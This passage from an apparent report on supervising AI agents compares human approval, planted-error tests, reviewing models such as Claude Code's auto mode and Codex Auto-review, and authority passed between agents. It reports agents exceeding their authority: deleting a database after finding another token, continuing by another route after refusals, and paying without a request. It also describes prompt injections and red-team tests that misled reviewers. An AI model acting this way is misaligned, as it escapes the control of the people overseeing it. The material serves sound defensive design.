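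An agent can instead list the steps it intends to take and carry them out after a person approves the whole plan once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) attributes this approach to the coding agent Devin. A plan shows what the steps are for. The user who asked for old branches to be cleaned up might have objected to a plan that included deletions on the shared server. But an agent writes its plan before it knows what problems it will meet. PocketOS's agent probably would not have listed "look for another access token", because it did that only after hitting a credential mismatch. Software therefore has to compare each action with the plan and ask the person again when the agent departs from it.

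With a threshold, the agent asks for approval only when an action exceeds a set amount or risk rating. This saves the most time when a few actions account for most of the possible loss. Like the invoice agent's weekly payment cap, the threshold has to cover running totals as well as single actions.

People can also review actions afterwards, as when Dayos audits a sample of tickets every two weeks. Nobody has to wait, and the reviewer sees what happened. This suits only actions that someone can still undo by the time of the review.

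### Where products stop to ask

IMDA recommends approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final medical or legal decision, or doing anything that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
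- **Limits that users set themselves**, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

If nobody is available to approve, or no rule covers a new kind of action, IMDA advises refusing by default.

Most products let agents read more freely than write. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's cases, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a familiar command looks suspicious, for example because someone has changed a command that used to fetch documentation so that it also writes a file. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Mistral's agent stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. That rule is easy to understand, but it treats a small calendar change the same as a mass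 deletion.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for connected apps: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include "allow everything", but it may be available for individual apps. Agents that companies build in ChatGPT need approval for write actions by default, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that their authors can change this.

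Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, have built-in rules about when to ask for approval, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A dot that does background research without being asked has only read-only tools. Each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, which arrived in November, needs a security check such as a fingerprint or Face ID, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). A fingerprint confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but that person may not have read the total. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' own sites. It advises users to tell their dot that a budget is a spending limit and does not authorise a purchase.

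OpenAI is reducing how often its agents ask for approval. It plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. In December it said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026)).

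Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from 14 August, a second model would review actions in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Claude Code returns to manual approval if that model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. xAI's Grok Bot also runs most actions after an automatic check. In *Use Grok Bot*, xAI advises users to set explicit limits on actions such as making purchases, deleting data, changing permissions and accepting legal terms.

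### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on human reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

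Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The second model blocked 89% of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance could shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers weren't risking their own customers or code, and may have realized that nothing they approved would matter. But knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late in a session or whether its timing was random. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the results, which it published to support making automated review the default in its product.

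Data from real use suggests that the problem also occurs outside the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may deserve rejection more often. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to steer the work, while rejecting a single command usually only interrupts it.

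Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Others write rules that let Claude Code run any Python program without asking, which in practice allows almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The reports don't measure how often automatic approval leads to problems, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

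Users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions don't necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined permission decisions by software practitioners, suggests that they may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A product that treats a hundred quick approvals as a preference for fewer checks could therefore be wrong about what the user wants.

Some experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed. In its February study of agent use, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets these results as a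 shift from approval to watching, which is plausible, though a user who has already approved a step has less need to interrupt it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often users stopped something dangerous. Watching also fails when an agent acts too quickly for anyone to interrupt, as in PocketOS's nine-second deletion.

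Asking people to approve each action worked much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

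The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands. More than a third of Yan's actions were excessive, so participants had reason to stay suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request per session. 18 requests are too few to tire most people. The two studies also counted different things. Yan counted any unrequested action as excessive, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved that call, and they may well have wanted it.

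### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, and *L* the average loss if a wrong action goes through. Without a review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the wrong actions reduces this to *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*), but adds the cost of the review, *r*. The review pays for itself if

*p* × *L* × (1 − *c*) + *r* < *p* × *L*

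which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *c* > *r*

In the invented invoice example, one payment in 200 is wrong, so *p* is 0.5%. Suppose a wrong payment costs 4,000 dollars on average and a review costs 1.50 dollars, based on two minutes' work at 45 dollars an hour. The expected loss is then 20 dollars per payment. The value of a review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. In the table, the 80% rate for an attentive reviewer is invented, and the early and late rates come from Anthropic's experiment, although checking invoices is a different task.

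| Share of errors caught | Saving per review | Saving with a 24-hour hold | Smallest loss worth a review, without a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | $16.00 | $6.40 | $375 |
| **17%** | $3.40 | $1.36 | About $1,765 |
| **5%** | $1.00 | $0.40 | $6,000 |

Reviewing all 1,000 payments costs 1,500 dollars a month. An attentive reviewer saves the company 16,000 dollars, but one who catches only 5% of bad payments saves 1,000, which is less than the review costs. The company breaks even if the reviewer catches 7.5%.

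The third column shows how a hold changes *L*. If a payment waits 24 hours before it leaves, the company can cancel it for free if it discovers an error in some way other than the review, such as through a daily comparison with the accounts. If that happens with 60% of wrong payments, the average loss falls from 4,000 to 1,600 dollars, and a review at a 17% catch rate no longer covers its cost. If the company has no other way to discover errors within the day, *L* stays at 4,000 dollars, and the hold only gives the reviewer time to work.

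The last column rearranges the rule into a threshold. A person should review an action if *L* is greater than *r* ÷ (*p* × *c*). The threshold is 375 dollars for an attentive reviewer and rises as attention falls, so a company with tired reviewers should send them fewer payments, and only the larger ones.

IMDA's checkpoints fit the same rule, since high-stakes and irreversible actions have a large *L* and unusual behaviour suggests a large *p*. If payments to recently changed bank accounts were wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss on each would be 400 dollars, and a review would save 20 dollars on average even if reviewers caught only 5% of errors. If a better agent lowers *p* to 0.1%, routine review costs more than it saves unless reviewers catch at least 37.5% of errors, which automation bias may make hard.

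The value of a review also depends on how long it takes. At 45 dollars an hour, a two-minute review that caught 80% of errors would save the company 14.50 dollars per payment after its cost. A five-second review costs about six cents, so even if it caught only 5% of errors, it would save 94 cents per payment. The larger danger of a hurried review is that managers believe someone has checked the payments properly and relax other limits.

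Each extra approval request can also make reviews of the others less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day can be safer than one that sends 500. Suppose a reviewer sees ten payments a day with an expected loss of 20 dollars each. At a 17% catch rate, the reviews prevent 34 dollars of loss. If the reviewer must also check 50 minor actions with an expected loss of one dollar each, and the catch rate for all 60 falls to 5%, the reviews prevent only 12.50 dollars of loss and take six times as much work.

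The rule uses averages, so it suits frequent losses that a company can absorb. A company may reasonably review a payment that could bankrupt it even if review isn't justified under the rule, and the law may require a person to decide, whatever the cost. *L* should also include harm to outsiders, like the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list. A reviewer who stops good payments adds late fees and complaints to *r*.

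### Writing a request someone can judge

The wording of a request affects *c* as much as the reviewer's diligence does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* observes that some products have asked little more than "Allow this action?", which leaves users close to guessing. Showing the exact command is not always better. The command `python3 setup.py` is short and looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives it as an example of an uninformative request, and such requests contributed to 31 of the paper's 290 reports.

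IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and including the risk or a confidence score. The response options should also suit the decision. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, while a person reviewing a plan may need to edit it. For high-risk actions, the reviewer can be required to write a justification before approving or rejecting. This slows the reviewer down, though people who handle many requests may start pasting the same justification each time.

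CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, it explains where the copy will go, that it will ask for a password and that the original data will stay unchanged. Such explanations help only if they are right. If PocketOS's agent mistook the data it was deleting for test data, its explanation to a reviewer would have repeated the mistake. Reviewers should therefore see the important facts from the systems the action affects, with the agent's explanation shown separately.

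A useful approval request for an invoice might show a payment of 4,180 dollars, a matching unpaid balance on the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the date the supplier's bank details last changed. It would also show when the payment leaves and whether anyone can recall it afterwards. A reviewer could check these facts in well under two minutes, which would lower *r* and probably raise *c*.

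Some actions look harmful only when seen with earlier ones. An experimental screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links a proposed action to the relevant history and shows their combined consequence. For example, a reviewer could see, without searching a log, that a payment would go to an account number that came from an earlier email.

The request also has to make clear how much the person is approving. OpenAI's approval cards can offer "Allow once", permission for future low-risk actions on the same account, or "Always allow". These choices appear close together but have very different consequences, and someone in a hurry may pick a broader one to avoid being asked again.

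A refusal also needs a clear scope. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Taking another route is often useful, for example when an agent cannot write to a protected folder and saves the file elsewhere. But if the person objected to the result rather than the method, the harness should record the objection and block other ways of reaching that result.

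### Keeping reviewers attentive

Reducing the number of approval requests is the remedy with the most data behind it. Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. Cursor says it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in a mode that uses a second model for some actions. Asking only about irreversible actions could reduce requests even more. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's February study, an agent that makes 500 calls would ask four times. However, this approach would miss harmful combinations of reversible steps.

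By these numbers, people see fewer requests, but they may not judge the remaining ones better. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. In one group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to a person. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excess, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by those who reviewed all 18 actions. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment could not test whether fewer requests help over a full working day.

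A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. This cut the average number of approval requests to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a permission system protects them.

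The comparison is limited because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that rules written by users will be strict. A company can avoid part of the problem by setting strict limits itself, as the invoice company did when it removed the agent's access to bank details.

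To check whether reviewers are paying attention, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA gives no data on whether these measures improve oversight, and rejection rates and response times are easy to misread. A low rejection rate may mean that people are approving actions without reading them, or that the agent makes few errors. At the invoice company, a perfect reviewer would reject about five of 1,000 payments a month and one who caught 17% of errors would reject about one, so it could take months to tell them apart.

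Response times give a faster warning in extreme cases. Someone who approves a payment in three seconds has not opened the purchase order. But a minute's delay may mean that the approver read carefully or took a phone call, and an expert can recognise a routine invoice quickly.

A company can measure the catch rate directly by planting false requests among the real ones and recording whether the reviewer stops them. Anthropic's experiment was essentially a large test of this kind, and it shows that the method can reveal a weakness that does not appear in approval counts. The experiment did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. It plausibly does, because a reviewer who finds something wrong every few days has more reason to look, but a company would have to measure the effect.

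Suppose the invoice company sends its reviewer only the ten largest payments each day and adds one planted error. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would see 20 planted errors and, on average, one real error. If the reviewer caught half the planted errors, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the company would need several months for a reliable estimate. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, including invoices that match a genuine order but ask for payment before delivery. Approving a planted error must never release money, which the company can ensure by changing only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did.

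## Letting a second model review actions

If a company's human reviewers catch few planted errors, it can give part of the job to a second model, which does not tire and usually responds within seconds. In March 2026, Anthropic released such a reviewer for Claude Code, called auto mode. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### How auto mode decides

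Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers, and most actions never reach the second model. The lowest tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, and anything the user has allowed through a narrow rule. These actions run at once. The middle tier is edits to files inside the project folder, which also run at once because the user can check them later through version control. The top tier is everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and starting subagents. Each of these waits for the second model's decision.

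Auto mode suspends broad permission rules that a user has written, such as one that allows every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the second model's review. Rules that forbid an action or require a person's approval still apply, and the harness checks them before the second model reviews the action, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. If the second model returns no verdict, the harness blocks the action.

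The review has a fast filter and a slower second stage. The filter gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run without further review. If the filter blocks an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the second stage, which takes more computation, is rarely needed.

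Both stages follow written instructions that list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletions, switching off logs, searching for stray passwords and changing jobs the agent did not start. The model then looks for a permitted exception and for evidence that the user asked for the action. It should assess an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model evaluates the script. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked it. The reviewer should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

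### What the reviewing model receives

The reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages, because an agent trying to finish a task can write a persuasive excuse, such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to post a file of passwords to a stranger's address, and the agent obeys. The reviewing model doesn't see the page, only the command to post the passwords, which the user did not request.

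The drawback is that the reviewer lacks facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with both of these, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. A separate scanner reads the tool results and warns the agent when one looks like an injection.

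When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, or stops if nobody is available.

### Codex and Chrome

OpenAI and Google also use reviewing models, but at different points. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, and a reviewer called Auto-review examines only its requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions.

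*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check an agent that operates the Chrome browser. The critic vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task and asks the user before the agent opens a banking site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase.

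| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) | User Alignment Critic (Chrome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it reviews** | Shell commands and most other actions beyond reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits | Each action the agent proposes |
| **What it receives** | The user's messages and the tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the tool results | A description of the action, with no unfiltered web content |
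| **When it gives up** | Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session | Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews | Repeated failures |

Codex's reviewer has the most evidence. It can look up missing facts, though OpenAI's Auto-review documentation says it rarely does. Because it can read tool results, it might discover that a job belongs to a colleague. But it can also read an attacker's text or the agent's justifications for its actions, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving commands. Google chose to give its Critic less context so that a web page cannot directly influence it.

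On invented test cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% are not all mistakes, because users approve some requests without reading them. Parker gives no error rates for the Critic.

### The first error rates for auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic published results on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the slower stage added, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

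What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 20 of every 10,000 reviewed actions are dangerous:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous actions blocked, of 20** | About 19 | About 17 |
| **Dangerous actions allowed** | About 1 | About 3 |
| **Harmless actions blocked, of 9,980** | About 848 | About 40 |

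The slower stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through about two additional dangerous actions. Even so, seven in ten of the remaining blocks are mistakes, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1. A person reviewing every block would soon learn to dismiss them. Auto mode avoids this by sending the block to the agent instead, which usually finds another way.

The limits on repeated blocks also look sensible at these rates. Harmless work would produce twenty blocks only after about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three blocks in a row would almost never occur by chance if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries a similar command may well be wrongly blocked again.

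The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It left out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewing model might also find harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. The agent chose to overwrite the shared history of the code, and the reviewer accepted the request as permission, although the user hadn't mentioned overwriting. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions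 but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### A test made of vague requests

Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests, called AmPermBench, to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The wording ranged from exact job names to vague remarks such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The requests also varied in how many items they seemed to cover and in whether a mistake would affect live systems. For each request, an answer key listed what the user had authorised. Items with similar names, some of which belonged to other people, were off limits.

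Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Edits to project files, never reviewed** | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| **Actions the second model reviewed** | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| **All actions** | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The unreviewed edits account for a little under half of the misses. The agent often could not find the usual command for a task, so it edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. It was not trying to evade the reviewer. In the benchmark, deleting a line from that file counted as deleting the item. In many real systems, editing a local file would not do this, but it can where a company manages its servers or data through files in the project folder.

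Even if the second model had reviewed those edits and caught all 51, auto mode would still have missed 64 of 142 unsafe actions, or 45%. The reviewer missed a larger share of unsafe actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%), though part of that gap reflects a different mix of tasks. A command to delete one named branch, for example, looks routine, and the reviewer can't tell from the command that the branch is a colleague's. It would need the tool results, which auto mode withholds.

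The agent safely completed 32.8% of whole tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without any approval, a difference of about four tasks.

The 17% and 81% miss rates have different denominators. Anthropic's figure is the share missed among actions that people had noticed going too far in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues measured misses in tasks they had designed so that permitted and forbidden targets were nearly identical, and their 81% also counts edits that the second model never received. The fairer comparison is between 17% and 70.3%, which excludes those edits, though it still compares an ordinary workload with a stress test. More than half of the agent's actions in AmPermBench were unsafe, a far higher share than would be expected in ordinary office work.

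A company's miss rate therefore depends on how its staff write instructions, and it should not expect either number. If all 20 dangerous actions in the earlier example resembled the ones the second model reviewed in AmPermBench, about 14 would get through instead of three. A team that names the branch or job it means should do better than one that asks an agent to "tidy things up". The AmPermBench results are also limited because the test used one model, ran each request once, and relied on another Claude model to classify the actions. A person who checked 50 of those classifications agreed with 44.

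### The evidence from August 2026

Anthropic published four more kinds of evidence when it made auto mode the default. The largest experiment was its own study in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the total only to 943, so a distracted person adds almost nothing as a second check. But the commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, and the experiment did not test the vague requests on which auto mode does worst.

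The company also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

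This comparison comes from real work, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, to use invented numbers, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode or the number of sessions it graded.

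Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks it had withheld. The improved reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This result matters most because Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to those attacks. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic describes the work as a joint pilot and does not say who paid for it.

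It did commission the remaining test, from a company called Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injections ten times each, for 720 attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the test could hardly measure what auto mode added, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success.

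The same test is more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a fall of about two-thirds. The testers used their own browser connection instead of the companies' protected ones, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. A researcher later got harmful code to run by using a series of steps that each looked harmless, so a perfect score against 72 prepared attacks does not guarantee protection against a new one.

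### Harm that a command does not reveal

A reviewing model may not know what code a command will run, just as a person shown `python3 setup.py` may not. For example, `make clean && make` is usually used to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on a separate file of instructions in the project, and could include the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Without approval, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% in auto mode. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the rates were 19.7% and 14.8%. The researchers ran Claude Code with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these are not Claude Code's own error rates. The results still suggest that the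 design has a limit that a better model may not remove.

The proposed remedy, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before approval. Software records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which outside addresses it tried to contact. The reviewing model receives a short report of these effects, then keeps or discards the result. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader set.

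Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. In the researchers' own test program, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had only the conversation, and 1.0% when it had the report of the command's effects. A stricter reviewer without that report would mostly have blocked more of both the dangerous tasks and the harmless ones.

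Caper must be able to discard a command's effects, so it cuts off the network while the command runs. It can show that a program tried to contact a bank, but it can't test what a payment would do. It covers only shell commands, and a program that detects the test environment could run harmlessly there and cause harm later. Wu and colleagues also built the hidden-tool tasks themselves, though the broader set of tasks came from others.

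### When automated review is enough

The case for a reviewing model is strongest when the realistic alternative is no review. For users who had switched off approval requests, a reviewer is an improvement even if it misses 17% of overeager actions, or most of them. A reviewer can also reasonably replace a person who approves requests by habit, particularly when the agent works in a sandbox, the user's instructions specify what to act on and someone can undo a mistake. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended isolated environments.

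A second model is a poor replacement for a person who reads carefully, and Anthropic concedes that such a person may be worse off with auto mode. A person should clarify any vague instruction that could lead to an irreversible action before the agent acts, because the model reviews vague instructions least reliably and the loss would be permanent. If an action should never be taken, a fixed rule is better than review by a model or a person. PocketOS, for example, needed a credential that could not delete its database, whether or not a second model would have approved the command.

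A reviewing model would be cheap for the invented invoice company. Wu and colleagues report a cost of about two cents per coding task. The expected loss on each payment is 20 dollars, so the model would pay for itself even if it caught very few errors. False alarms could cost the company more than the model does. If the model wrongly stopped 0.4% of good payments, it would stop about four a month, but at the 31.9% rate measured in AmPermBench it would stop more than 300. Both rates come from software work, so the company would have to measure the rate on its own invoices.

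A reviewer built like auto mode would also receive the agent's request to pay 4,180 dollars without the purchase order or the delivery record, so it couldn't tell a correct payment from one for goods that never arrived. The company should therefore use ordinary software to check payment requests against those records and have its employee keep reviewing the largest payments. The second model is more useful for detecting when the agent departs from its instructions, for example by trying to pay a supplier when an employee had only asked why the invoice was late.

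## Passing authority from one agent to another

Suppose an employee at the invoice company asks an orchestrator agent why a supplier's invoice is late. The orchestrator finds that nobody has paid it and tells a payment subagent to pay it. The subagent receives this instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so it looks like an order from the employee. The subagent pays the supplier, although the employee only asked a question.

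The orchestrator could not make payments, and the employee had not requested one, but the subagent had permission to pay and accepted the instruction without questioning it. The task gained authority as it passed between agents, even though nobody attacked the system. A company can solve this problem among its own agents because it sets their permissions and can record every message between them. It has much less control over agents that other organisations run.

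### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Engineers had given Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write to any file in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

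The compiler had authority from both the user and its own special permission, but no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Protecting the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

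An agent that serves several employees is in the same position as the compiler. Its account needs permission for everything any of them may request, so a junior clerk could get it to do something only the finance director may order. IMDA notes that current systems for checking identity assume a single individual and have difficulty with agents that act for several people with different permissions.

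*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies the idea to an example from procurement. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests, which lead it to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work.

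In another of the guidance's examples, no tool is compromised. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to every file, so it deletes the logs. The system checked whether the agent could delete them, but it should have checked whether the person asking was allowed to have them deleted.

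### What a signature proves

Agents can sign their messages cryptographically by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. A valid signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is authorized to make its request or that the message is true.

| Question | How to check | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Did this agent send the message?** | Verify the signature against a register of the company's agents | An attacker steals the agent's key |
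| **May it ask for this?** | Look up the permissions of the agent and of the person it acts for | The gym's server lets one member cancel another's place |
| **Is the content true?** | Consult an independent record, such as a delivery note | An agent passes on an invented stock figure |

Bird's agent would have passed an identity check because it was using his own account. The procurement agent would have passed too. A hijacked agent still has its key, so it can put a valid signature on a false message.

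The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to authenticate every call between agents, keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent that is not on it. This keeps out impostors, but the company still has to answer the other two questions separately. For example, if an agent sends a signed message saying that the finance director has approved a payment, the signature proves only that the agent sent the message. The payment software should look for the approval in the company's own records.

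### Tokens that carry limited authority

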